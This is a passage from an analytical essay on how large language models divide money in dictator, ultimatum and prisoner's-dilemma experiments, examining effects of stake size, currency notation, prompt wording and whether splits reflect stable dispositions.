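DeepSeek-R1 kept nearly everything at every amount, as would a player who was self-interested or who followed the advice. GPT-4 did not follow the advice and stayed within 3 percentage points of an even split. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to keep a larger share as the amount grew, as people also tend to do, though the share did not rise at every step.

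Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K1.5 are harder to explain. Sonnet divided 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees equally but kept 80 percent of 2,000. GPT-5.1 also kept by far its largest share at 2,000 rupees. Kimi gave nearly half at 200 and 20,000 rupees but much less at the other three amounts. Concern for the value of the money does not easily explain why a player would become selfish at 2,000 rupees, roughly 24 dollars, and fair again at 200,000.

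Random sampling can't explain these jumps, because Sonnet gave exactly 20 percent of the 2,000 rupees in all 300 answers. However, only the sentence about wealth varied in the task's wording across those answers, so a different wording might remove the jumps.

### The same amounts in the ultimatum game

A proposer who understands the ultimatum game and wants to earn money should offer at least as much in it as in the dictator game, since the other player might reject a low offer. Five of the ten models generally did: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at 200,000 rupees), GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Opus 4.1. The other five mostly gave more in the dictator game, and Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish between the two games.

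GPT-4 gave 49 percent of 20 rupees in the dictator game and offered 17 percent in the ultimatum game. A model that could not tell the games apart would give about the same amount in both, so GPT-4 reacted to the difference, but in the wrong direction.

The prompts may be partly responsible. In the ultimatum version, Polachek and colleagues add an argument that a responder who wants to earn as much as possible should accept any positive offer. This makes the case for a low offer longer and more detailed than in the dictator version, and the extra text may have made GPT-4 more likely to give a low number.

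The jump at 2,000 rupees almost disappears in the ultimatum game. GPT-5.1 offered 44, 43 and 42 percent of 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, and Sonnet offered 40 percent of both 200 and 2,000. The jump therefore depends on the rules or wording of the dictator game as well as on the amount.

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its ultimatum offer each time the stake rose, as people did in India, but its offers started at 6 percent and fell to zero. Opus 4.1 shows that a model can have nearly the same overall stake effect as people but a different pattern of offers. With the basic ultimatum prompt, its coefficient on the logarithm of the stake is −0.019, compared with −0.020 for people, yet its offers rose from 23 percent of 20 rupees to 37 percent of 200, then fell to 8 percent of 2,000 before rising to 13 percent.

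### Prior wealth and a repeated sentence

Polachek and colleagues also ran the ultimatum game with a second prompt. The original prompt already begins by asking the model to respond as if it were human, and the second adds "Respond as if you are human." just before the request for a number.

The table shows how the stake, prior wealth and the added sentence changed the ultimatum offer. The figures are regression estimates in percentage points and combine both versions of the prompt.

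| Proposer | Tenfold larger stake | 493 rupees of prior wealth | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in India | −4.6 | +1.1 | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0 | −9.1 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4 | +0.7 | −14.9 | +15.0 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | −9.1 | +5.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.5 | −4.3 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −2.3 | +1.0 | +3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.1 | −2.1 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.2 | −1.4 | +7.7 |
| Kimi K1.5 | −1.6 | −14.8 | +30.3 |
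| Opus 4.1 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +20.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −0.9 | −1.3 | −6.7 |

Adding a sentence that repeated an instruction already in the prompt raised Kimi's offers by 30 points, more than twice the change that the regression predicts for people when the stake grows a thousandfold. The extra sentence also weakened the effect of the stake on Opus's offers, shrinking the coefficient from −0.019 to −0.002. Sonnet offered exactly 30 percent in all 1,500 answers with the extra sentence. Most of the models that offered more with the sentence had not been unusually stingy without it, so Polachek and colleagues interpret the change as sensitivity to wording rather than knowledge of how people play.

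Prior wealth changes how much the stake matters to the proposer without changing the amount to be divided. A gain of 20 rupees means less to someone who already has 493. Nine of the ten models offered less when they had prior wealth, while the effect on people was not significant.

This could be a sensible response to value. A richer proposer can better afford a rejection and may therefore risk a lower offer. But a richer proposer can also better afford to be generous, which would raise the offer, so the ultimatum game doesn't give a clear test. The dictator game would, because the recipient can't reject the offer and only the second effect remains. Polachek and colleagues estimate the effect of wealth only for ultimatum offers, but they have published their data, so others could check its effect in the dictator game.

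Sonnet's published average gift from 20,000 rupees was 35 percent, with a standard error of 0.009. Those figures would result if exactly half of the 300 answers gave 50 percent and half gave 20 percent, since that mixture has a standard deviation of 0.15, and 0.15/√300 is about 0.009. Half of the queries mentioned 493 rupees of prior wealth and half mentioned none, so Sonnet probably gave one fixed answer in each case. If so, Sonnet never proposed keeping 0.65 of the money, the average shown in the table.

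### Stakes in other games

The effect of the amount also differs from model to model in other games. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models propose how to divide 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 dollars in the ultimatum game, without advising them to offer little. Each tenfold increase lowered the average offer by 5 to 13 percentage points for four models, raised it by about 6 points for Gemma 3, and had no significant effect for GPT-5 mini.

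These averages combine four situations, in which the model either played for itself or advised a person, against either a person or another AI. When a DeepSeek model played for itself against another AI, each tenfold increase in the amount lowered its offer by 16 points. In the other three situations, the amount hardly affected its offer. When Gemma advised a person playing against an AI, the offer it recommended rose by 29 points per tenfold increase, but when it played for itself against an AI, its offer fell by 15. A study of only one situation could have found that larger stakes make Gemma more generous or less generous, depending on which one it tested.

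In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied all the penalties in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In theory, scaling the penalties does not change the best strategy, for the same reason that multiplying *v*(*p*) by *S* does not move the best split.

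Five models changed how often they cooperated, in different directions. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by 8 percentage points across the ten factors, and Grok 4.20's varied by 64, from 27 to 91 percent.

Most of the change occurred at factors of 1 or less, where many of the penalties are fractions. People tend to respond to stakes that are large relative to their income, so a model that imitated people should change most at large factors. The pattern fits better with a model that responds to the numbers themselves. Han and colleagues suggest that payoffs below 1 are rare in training text and break into different tokens, but they list three other possible causes and say that their design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

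The order of the amounts can also affect a model's choices. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, had three older models play prisoner's dilemmas for 100, 200 and 400 yen one after another. The models cooperated most in the first game and least in the last, regardless of the stakes. Presenting the amounts only in increasing order would have made it look as if larger stakes reduce cooperation. Using a separate conversation for each amount avoids this problem.

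### Conflicting results on the size of the pot

Cook and colleagues also varied the size of the pot in their dictator game and reported no clear effect. Their result seems to conflict with the large changes in the rupee experiment, though the two studies differ in several ways.

The experiment by Cook and colleagues and the rupee experiment have no models in common. Cook and colleagues tested open-weight models such as Gemma 3 and Phi 4, while most of the models in the rupee experiment are proprietary. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly responded to the amount there either, so an experiment on different models could find no effect of the amount without contradicting the rupee experiment.

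The prompts may matter more. Polachek and colleagues ask the model to act like a person but also explain why it should offer as little as possible, and these instructions point to different answers. In one ultimatum example with 20 rupees, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning switches repeatedly between 1 rupee, which the instructions favour, and 5 to 10 rupees, which it describes as more human, before ending at 5. When two answers are almost equally likely, a small change such as an extra zero may be enough to change which one the model gives. The amount would matter less with a prompt that clearly favours one answer.

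The choice of amounts can also hide an effect. For GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Kimi and Sonnet, the share each model kept differed by about 1 percentage point or less between 20 and 200,000 rupees. A researcher who tested only these two amounts would have concluded that the amount made no difference to these models, and would have missed a swing of 33 points in GPT-5.1 and 30 in Sonnet.

Testing all five amounts doesn't solve the problem if the analysis then fits a straight line. For GPT-5.1's five averages, a line fitted to the logarithm of the amount rises by about 1 percentage point per tenfold increase, or 4 points over the whole range. A line fitted to the amount in rupees falls by 15 points over the same range, because 200,000 is so far from the other amounts that the slope mostly depends on how its average differs from the average of the other four. The model can therefore appear to keep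 slightly more or considerably less as the amount grows, depending on which line is fitted, and neither line shows the peak at 2,000. Treating each amount as a separate category avoids this but requires more answers.

A follow-up could test that peak by keeping the prompt the same and asking Sonnet and GPT-5.1 to divide 1,900, 2,000 and 2,100 rupees, then writing the middle amount as "2,000.00" and "two thousand". If the models keep most of the money in all five versions, they may be responding to the size of the sum. If they return to an even split at 1,900 or when the number is in words, the value of the money is not the cause. Running the same amounts without the advice to offer as little as possible would show whether the peak depends on that advice.

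## What the currency or unit changes

Changing the unit in a dictator-game prompt can mean any of three things:

| What changes | Example | Should the split stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | 10 Bitcoin becomes 10 BTC | Yes |
| Value | 10 dollars becomes 10 bitcoin | Not necessarily |
| Kind of good | 10 dollars becomes 10 litres of water | Not necessarily |

BTC is the abbreviation for Bitcoin, so 10 BTC and 10 Bitcoin are the same endowment, and a consistent chooser would split them identically. Ten bitcoin are worth far more than 10 dollars, and a dictator might reasonably keep a larger share of a larger sum. There is also a legitimate reason to divide water or rice differently from money, because who needs them and what they need them for are different. All three changes keep the roles of dictator and recipient, so they are smaller than the change Cook and colleagues made when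 they recast the game as a currency trade.

Einwiller and colleagues varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit in the Passau study. Most models still typically split the endowment evenly, but Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". The researchers plot the results for water and rice but do not discuss them separately.

### BTC and Bitcoin

Comparing 10 BTC with 10 Bitcoin is the cleanest test in the study because both prompts describe the same endowment, so the endowment can't explain a different split. When the amount changes, by contrast, a model could be responding to the extra money.

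The evidence still comes from one pair of names and one model, and Einwiller and colleagues report no statistical test. A simple test would compare the two names' averages within each of the ten wordings. If the name made no difference, each name would be equally likely to have the higher average, ignoring ties. The probability that the same name would have the higher average in all ten wordings is then 2/1,024, or about 0.002. For at least nine of the ten, it is about 0.02.

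Nine out of ten is weaker evidence than it might seem, because such a difference could have turned up in any of the study's eight models. With eight independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent. Dividing the threshold by eight to correct for this gives about 0.006, and only a result of ten out of ten would meet it.

If the difference is real, Gemini may have treated 10 BTC as a larger amount than 10 Bitcoin, perhaps because "BTC" appears more often in text about trading and large sums. Gemini tended to give away a larger share of larger amounts. A researcher could test this explanation by asking Gemini, in separate conversations, what 10 BTC and 10 Bitcoin are worth. Gemini also extracted the numbers from its own answers, so the notation might have affected that step instead of the split.

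The cause could also be a trivial matter of formatting. The Passau template joins the amount and the unit without a space, as in "10$", so Gemini may have received "10BTC" and "10Bitcoin", which break into different tokens. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) found a prompt where changing a single white space turned Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer from yes to no, even at a temperature of zero. They found only one such case, by accident, but it involved the same model that reacted to "BTC".

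### The same euros in other words

The main experiment in *Cash or Comfort?* measures how models trade money against discomfort. Cedro and colleagues told six models to act as a user's assistant and accept or decline offers such as a partial refund for waiting another hour for an appointment. They varied the reward from 10 cents to 1,000 euros, repeated each query five times, and fitted a curve to the answers. The model's price for the inconvenience is the reward at which the curve crosses 50 percent acceptance.

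They then changed the wording while leaving the hour and the euros alone. The table shows some of the resulting prices in euros.

| Model | Baseline (English) | First person | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 1.19 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 6.14 | 1.72 | over 1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 4.41 | 3.95 | 2.59 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 2.49 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 4.76 |
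| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.93 | 90.32 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 6.74 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 5.94 |

Having the user ask for help directly in the first person ("I just arrived at an appointment") halved GPT-4o's price and multiplied Gemini's by six. Translation raised the price in 16 of 18 cases. Llama's answers barely changed with the first-person wording or the type of appointment, but in Chinese it turned down every reward up to 1,000 euros. Cedro and colleagues point out that the pattern doesn't fit well with one possible explanation, that the models inferred a higher cost of living from the language.

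Given these results, if an experiment compares dollars with yen by writing one prompt in English and the other in Japanese, a difference in the split could come from the language alone. The effect of language might be smaller than in the table, though, because most models strongly default to an even split in the dictator game and have no comparable default for the price of an hour.

Some models also tended to turn down rewards of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000 euros, although they accepted smaller ones. It makes no financial sense to accept slightly less than 10 euros but refuse 10. The cause could be the round number, or perhaps the phrase "0 cents", since the prompt states each reward in euros and cents. Asking the models to reason before answering greatly reduced the problem.

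### Separating the number from the value

To find out whether a model responds to a number or to what the money is worth, a researcher can cross two amounts with two currencies. Suppose the prompt states that 1 dollar is worth 100 yen:

| | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | worth $10 | worth $1,000 |
| Yen | worth $0.10 | worth $10 |

Ten yen matches 10 dollars in number, but it takes about 1,000 yen to match it in value. The next table gives invented figures for the share of the endowment kept by models that each respond to only one of its features.

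| The model responds to | 10 dollars | 1,000 dollars | 10 yen | 1,000 yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Number | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Name of the currency | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A model that responds to value splits 10 dollars and 1,000 yen the same way. One that responds to the number splits 10 dollars as it would 10 yen, and one that responds to the currency's name ignores the amount.

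A model may respond to more than one feature, and the four cells can't distinguish every combination. For example, a model that ignores value could keep 60 percent of 10 dollars, add 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number, and subtract 10 points whenever the word "yen" appears. It would keep 0.60, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.60, the same shares as the value-driven model in the first row.

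The number and the exchange rate together determine the value. Let *n* and *v* be the changes in the retained share for a tenfold increase in the number and in the value, and let *c* be the effect of the word "yen". Moving from 10 to 1,000 in either currency shifts the share by 2*n* + 2*v*. Replacing dollars with yen at the same number shifts it by *c* − 2*v*, because the endowment is now worth a hundredth as much. These two equations have three unknowns, so they cannot determine *n*, *v* and *c* separately.

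A researcher can solve this by changing the exchange rate while keeping the number and the unit's name the same. Experimenters who study people often state endowments in points and say what a point is worth. For example, *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games* (2025) describes a dictator game in which people divided 100 points worth 1 euro in total. A researcher testing a model could make the 100 points worth 1 euro in one condition and 100 euros in the other. The shift is then 2*v*, or 10 percentage points for the value-driven model above and zero for its imitator. The stated rate introduces another number, so it would be wise to express it in several ways, such as "a point is worth 1 cent" and "100 points are worth 1 euro".

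The same approach could help explain why some of the models that Polachek and colleagues tested kept an unusually large share of 2,000 rupees (about 24 dollars). If the models also keep most of 2,000 dollars but split 24 dollars evenly, the number is the likely cause. If they keep most of 24 dollars but not most of 2,000 dollars, the likely cause is the money's value.

Some researchers fix the endowment's value instead of its number. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, had GPT-3.5 play members of six small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania, and set the endowment at a day's wage, as in fieldwork with people. This keeps the endowment's value relative to income the same across societies. But wages differ between places, so the number may differ too, and a model that responds to numbers could produce differences that look cultural.

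#### Money illusion in hotel prices

Economists use the term *money illusion* for a tendency to respond to the number on a price or wage instead of what the money can buy. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this in models. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose a hotel room for a user from each of 240 pairs. The rooms differed in price and in features such as the view and access to a club. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each model would pay for each feature, first with prices in Hong Kong dollars and then with the same prices converted to US dollars, at 0.13 US dollars to the Hong Kong dollar.

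A surcharge of 800 Hong Kong dollars converts to 104 US dollars. A model that responded only to the size of the number would therefore pay about 7.7 times as much for the same feature when prices were in US dollars. The estimates were broadly similar in both currencies, with exceptions such as a more extreme value for club access from GPT-4o. Wording had a larger effect than currency. Removing a clause that said the club served breakfast and evening cocktails reduced the value of access by roughly half in all three models, though that clause also told the models what they were paying for.

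The result rules out the simplest form of money illusion in this task, but it doesn't show that the models know what either currency is worth. A room at 2,400 costs one and a half times as much as a room at 1,600 in any currency, so a model that compared prices only as ratios would make the same choices in both conditions. A model that always gives half in the dictator game would also make the same choice in both.

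Models may also be worse at judging the value of less familiar currencies. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) found that models performed best, on average, with the default units (US dollars for money). A model that splits 10 dollars differently from the equivalent sum in a rarer currency may have misjudged the exchange rate. It would help to detect this if researchers stated the rate in the prompt and separately asked the model to convert the sum.

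### Two invented currencies

People's preference for a currency may also affect a model's choices. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this with two made-up currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which the models could not have read about in training. They told the models that the two were objectively equal and exchanged one to one, but that people preferred one of them, for example choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. In half of the sessions, the researchers swapped the names.

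The models then chose between a sure payment and a lottery with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. Since the currencies are equal in value, the lottery always pays 10 units. The sure payment was 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency, so a model that took 5 Tenits gave up half the value to get the currency it favoured. The researchers ran 100 sessions for each version of the prompt with GPT-4o and with Qwen2.5-72B.

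Both models were more likely to take the sure payment when it was in the currency people preferred. This pattern appeared in 37.5 percent of sessions when the sure payment was 10 and in 17 percent when it was 5. The paper gives the standardised effect size as 0.61 in one place and 0.82 in another, which are medium and large by the usual convention.

It may be reasonable to follow people's preference when doing so costs nothing, because people might have an unstated reason to like Tenits. Yechiam and Tarabeih therefore reversed the numbers, so that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone who thinks the currencies are equal would make that choice, so it isn't evidence of a preference for Tenits. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before (effect size 0.72), and GPT-4o inferred in every session that people preferred Tenits.

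I think this second result is a little less damning than it looks, because the prompt still began with the statement that people "tend to treat them differently", and a human reader might also take the examples that followed as illustrations of a preference. But a model that understood the one-to-one exchange rate had no reason to take 5 Tenits over a lottery that always pays 10.

The experiment suggests that models can learn to prefer one unit over another from descriptions of what people choose, even when the units have the same value. Training text contains many such descriptions of real currencies, so models may have learned similar preferences among "dollars", "yen" and "BTC". The experiment did not involve a second player, so it does not show whether these preferences affect how a model shares money.

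An ordinary dictator game could easily miss a copied preference. If a model values each Tenit 20 percent more than each Tana, every split of 10 Tenits is worth 20 percent more to it than the same split of 10 Tanas, so the best split under the inequality-aversion formula doesn't change. A mixed endowment would be a better test, because a model given 10 Tenits and 10 Tanas could keep all the Tenits and give away all the Tanas. That is an even split at the stated exchange rate, but it leaves the model with the currency it favours.

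### Water and rice

Switching from money to water changes what a fair division is. Suppose two people have 10 litres to last until help arrives. If each needs 3 litres, the dictator can keep anywhere from 30 to 70 percent and both will have enough. If each needs 8 litres, there is enough for only one of them. Some people would still divide the water evenly, leaving both short, while others would make sure that one person has enough. Dividing 10 dollars rarely raises this problem, because a person who is short of money can often earn or borrow more.

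If a model kept a smaller share of water than of dollars, that would be weak evidence of generosity, because giving away all the water could be the sensible answer for a player that needs none. A model has no use for dollars either, but a prompt can ask it to imagine being a player who wants money, and many texts describe such players. An AI assistant has a less obvious reason to keep 5 litres of water from someone who might drink it.

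The Passau prompt doesn't specify whether anyone is thirsty or hungry. A model has to fill in these facts, and two models could give different answers because they fill them in differently. If a model assumes that both players need the water equally, an even split makes as much sense as it does for money.

*Fair Like Us?* (2026) uses allocation prompts with whole objects, such as a tent, a blanket and a water container, which are harder to divide than water or rice. It states what each object is worth to the model's character. In one example, a box of ten relief items for refugees is worth 193 dollars in total. Two people could not split it into shares of equal value, because every item is worth a whole number of dollars and the total is odd. The water container is worth 5 dollars and the jacket 25, so a model that divides by the stated values may give little weight to thirst. The example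 also differs from a more neutral version in both the people and the setting, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the goods.

To test rice as a unit, a researcher could compare three endowments of equal value: 20 dollars, 10 kilograms of rice that the players can only sell for 2 dollars a kilogram, and 10 kilograms that they can only eat. If the model splits the money and the rice for sale differently, that would suggest it is responding to the unit's name or to the number of units. If the split changes only when the players have to eat the rice, the model is probably responding to its use as food. The prompt for the third endowment should also specify how much food each player already has. Varying that amount would show whether the model gives more to a recipient who has none.

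## Whether a split reveals a stable disposition

A model that splits 10 dollars evenly a hundred times in a row seems to have a disposition to share. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under specified conditions, so the claim also covers untested cases, such as new amounts, prompts and tasks. Whether the evidence supports the claim depends partly on how strong the claimed disposition is.

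### Two notions of disposition

Let *s*(*c*) be the average share a model keeps under conditions *c*. The model has a *fixed tendency* if *s*(*c*) stays close to a single number for every *c*, say within 5 percentage points.

A model has a *conditional profile* if *s*(*c*) changes with the conditions but is the same whenever the conditions are the same. People's generosity often looks like this. Someone may tip well in restaurants and never give to charity, and a friend who knows this can predict their behavior quite well.

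Any repeatable behaviour counts as a conditional profile if every condition gets its own entry. A profile is only useful if it also predicts the model's splits under conditions that the researcher didn't use to build it.

Sonnet 4.5 is a good test case because it answered very consistently in the rupee experiment by Polachek and colleagues. It kept half of the smallest and largest amounts but 80 percent of 2,000 rupees, so a prediction that it always keeps half would be off by 30 percentage points at that amount.

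Sonnet has a conditional profile in the weak sense that it usually gave the same answer when the amount was the same. We can test whether this profile predicts anything by leaving out each of the three middle amounts in turn and estimating its share as the average of the shares for the two neighbouring amounts.

| Hidden amount | Guess from neighbours | Guess of one half | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
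| 200 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.575 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 20,000 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Guesses based on the neighbouring amounts are off by 12.5 points on average, compared with 15 for always guessing one half. The exact match at 20,000 rupees is partly luck, since Sonnet's average there probably mixes answers of 0.5 and 0.8. Three guesses are too few to be conclusive, and testing more closely spaced amounts might reveal a pattern. But the five known shares are little help in predicting what Sonnet would do with 5,000 rupees.

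In the ultimatum game, Sonnet always offered 30 percent when the prompt repeated the instruction to respond as a human, but its average offer ranged from 30 to 40 percent without the repetition. A researcher who ran only the version with the repetition would have seen what looked like a fixed tendency.

### Three sources of variation

Sonnet gave almost identical dictator-game answers when a prompt was repeated, but its answers still moved by 30 points when the wording or conditions changed. A model's answers can vary within a prompt, between wordings and between conditions, and each kind of variation has to be measured differently.

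| Source | How to measure it | Sonnet in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Within a prompt | Send the identical prompt many times | None at four of the five amounts |
| Between wordings | Rephrase the task and change nothing else | Unknown |
| Between conditions | Change the amount, wealth, unit or system prompt | Up to 30 points |

If every condition uses the same number of wordings and the same number of repetitions, the total variance is the sum of these three components. Sonnet's published averages suggest that it gave one fixed answer for each combination of amount and prior wealth. If so, it kept a share of 0.5 in seven of the ten combinations and 0.8 in the other three. The total variance would then be 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3² ≈ 0.019, a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. All of it would lie between conditions, so more repetitions of the same prompts would provide no new information.

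Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels (2024), in *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*, suggest estimating a model's uncertainty from repeated answers to one prompt. This works for that prompt, but a model can give a different answer to a slightly different prompt just as consistently. Sonnet gave the same answer every time at 200 rupees, and a very different answer every time at 2,000.

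A researcher could use the ten wordings in the Passau study to separate the first two sources, although Einwiller and colleagues pool them in their plots. The variance of the ten wordings' averages overstates the true variance between wordings, because each average contains some sampling noise. With ten answers per wording, subtracting a tenth of the variance within a prompt corrects for this. If the averages have a variance of 0.010 and the answers to one prompt have a variance of 0.020, the variance between wordings is 0.010 − 0.002 = 0.008.

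A model has a fixed tendency only if its splits vary little between wordings and between conditions. In a conditional profile, the splits can vary between conditions but must still vary little between wordings, because otherwise what the model does under a given condition depends on the exact wording of the prompt. Variation between runs of the same prompt is compatible with both, since a model could reliably keep half in 60 percent of runs and everything in the rest.

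### From a split to a disposition

Someone who moves from "the model split the money evenly" to "the model has a stable disposition to share" relies on four premises:

1. Equivalent prompts give the same split.
2. The split belongs to the model and not to its instructions.
3. The split expresses a trade-off between the model's benefit and someone else's.
4. The split predicts behaviour in other tasks.

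Weaker conclusions need fewer assumptions. To forecast how a model will answer the same game in new words, a researcher needs to assume only that the model responds similarly to equivalent prompts. Calling the split "sharing", in the sense of giving something up for another's sake, requires the assumption that the model faces a trade-off. Anyone who wants to use the result outside the game must assume that the split predicts behavior in other tasks.

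### Do equivalent prompts give the same split?

In some models, a split does not reveal a stable disposition. Gemini gave away far more when the unit was written "BTC" than when it was written "Bitcoin", and repeating an instruction already in the prompt raised Kimi's offers in the ultimatum game by 30 points.

A defender can reply that people fail the same test and economists still attribute preferences to them. In an earlier human experiment that Engel worked on, describing a prisoner's dilemma as a competition sharply reduced cooperation, though the payoffs were the same. Engel and colleagues then had GPT play differently framed versions of the game. The framing effects were strong and similar to those they expected from people when GPT played against itself, but they were weaker and followed a different pattern when it played against human participants.

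This defence is only partial. Engel and colleagues point out that a game's description contains cues about appropriate behaviour. A player who hears the word "competition" learns something about what others may do, so responding to it can be sensible. The abbreviation "BTC" contains no such information about the recipient or what is fair.

The premise that a split reflects a stable disposition is more plausible when applied to one model at a time. In the Passau study, DeepSeek and Claude hardly changed their splits between wordings, so their results may reflect such a disposition.

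For the other models, a researcher could average the share over many wordings of the prompt. If a model's share has a standard deviation of 15 points across wordings, the average over ten wordings has a standard error of 15/√10, or about 5 points. That average is fairly stable, but a user's prompt has only one wording, and the model's answer to it will still typically differ from the average by about 15 points.

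### Does the split belong to the model?

The prompt behind a split can supply the preference that a researcher then attributes to the model. In a further experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih tested this with loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B the abstract of one of three papers, each with a different estimate of how heavily people weigh losses relative to gains (1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times). The models then accepted or rejected a series of coin-toss bets.

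Someone who weighs losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains should refuse a bet that wins 6 dollars or loses 4, because the loss counts as 7.84 dollars. At a weight of 1.07, the loss counts as 4.28 dollars and the bet is attractive. The more loss aversion the abstract reported, the more the models showed in their own choices, even though the papers describe loss aversion as a bias.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information in the abstract, so a model that copied the reported preference was arguably following instructions. Dictator-game prompts can have the same problem. In the rupee experiment, for example, the prompt advised giving as little as possible.

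Comparing models under identical prompts is the best way to separate a model's disposition from the effect of the prompt's advice. DeepSeek-R1 kept everything and GPT-4 kept half, and the advice can't explain that difference because both models received it. Across the 50 published averages, which cover ten models at five amounts, differences between models account for about 85 percent of the variance. The other 15 percent comes from the same model keeping different shares of different amounts.

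The order of the models was also fairly stable. When they were ranked by the share they kept, the rank correlation between 20 rupees and 200,000 rupees was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Between 20 and 2,000 rupees it was 0.77, mainly because Sonnet moved from keeping the smallest share to sixth place out of ten.

A different prompt could still change the order of the models. In the game Cook and colleagues used, the two Llama 4 models gave Player A the same advice but kept shares 43 points apart when they played as Player A themselves. Both models received the same prompts, so the difference comes from the models, but it lies in how they respond to a role, which fits a conditional profile rather than a fixed tendency.

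### Does the split express a trade-off?

Economists have argued about whether a split reveals a stable disposition even when the dictators are people, who can use the money. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested this by changing what dictators were allowed to do. Students at the University of Maryland each received 5 dollars, and the dictators received another 5. In the baseline, a dictator could give the recipient up to 5 dollars. In other versions, the dictator could also take money from the recipient.

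| What the dictator can do | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The inequality-aversion formula that Cook and colleagues apply to models predicts that adding an option to take a dollar would not change how many people give. A dictator in the baseline has 10 dollars and the recipient has 5, so a gift of 2.50 makes them equal. Under the formula, anyone who gives dislikes having more than the recipient enough to prefer each step towards equality, and taking a dollar would increase the inequality. The share of people who gave should therefore have stayed at about 71 percent, but it fell by half.

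In the version with the one-dollar option, a larger share of dictators transferred nothing than in the baseline. This is also odd, because a new option can attract people away from the old ones but shouldn't make an old one more popular. The averages in the table and the average gift size imply that 10 of the 46 dictators took the dollar and 20 (43 percent) neither gave nor took, compared with 29 percent who transferred nothing in the baseline. The groups are small enough for the difference to be chance, but it is consistent with the fall in giving.

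List explains the results by social norms. In the ordinary game, an experimenter gives the dictator money and asks about sharing it. Giving nothing is then the most selfish choice, but it looks restrained when the dictator can also take money from the other player. Bardsley found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, which let dictators give up to seven units or take up to two.

Some dictators didn't take everything even when they could, so the results don't show that people care only about themselves. In the last version, both players first spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity, and two thirds of dictators then neither took nor gave any money. List concludes that social preferences matter, but not in the way the usual formulas describe. The size of a gift in the ordinary game is therefore a poor measure of how much a person values someone else's money.

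Models raise a further problem because money is useless to them. Some of their splits also don't fit the formula. It always favours giving nothing or giving half, unless every gift in between is equally good. In that case the answers would vary, but Sonnet gave 20 percent of 2,000 rupees every time.

Cook and colleagues write that the formula can rationalise essentially any behaviour in their dictator game. Sonnet's answer shows that this claim is too strong, at least for repeated answers to one prompt. A formula with curved terms could make 20 percent the best choice, but it would also need to explain why Sonnet preferred to give half of 200 rupees.

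A researcher could run List's versions on a model, with the same starting amounts. A model that equalises the two players' money would give 2.50 dollars in every unearned version, while one that infers what is acceptable from the listed options would give less as the options for taking grew. Some of Ma's trials already let the model take money from the recipient, so the comparison needs no new kind of game.

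### Does the split predict other behaviour?

The evidence on humans also conflicts. List asks why people who send money to anonymous strangers in the laboratory rarely do so outside it. Ma cites a 2023 study by Wang and Navarro-Martinez that found a modest correlation between behavior in such experiments and generosity in real life, and a 2019 study by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez that found no link.

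Noise in the measurements could account for some of the disagreement. Suppose the true correlation between generosity in the game and generosity outside it is *ρ*. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning the fraction of the variation in each that isn't noise. The correlation that a researcher observes is then about

*ρ* × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂).

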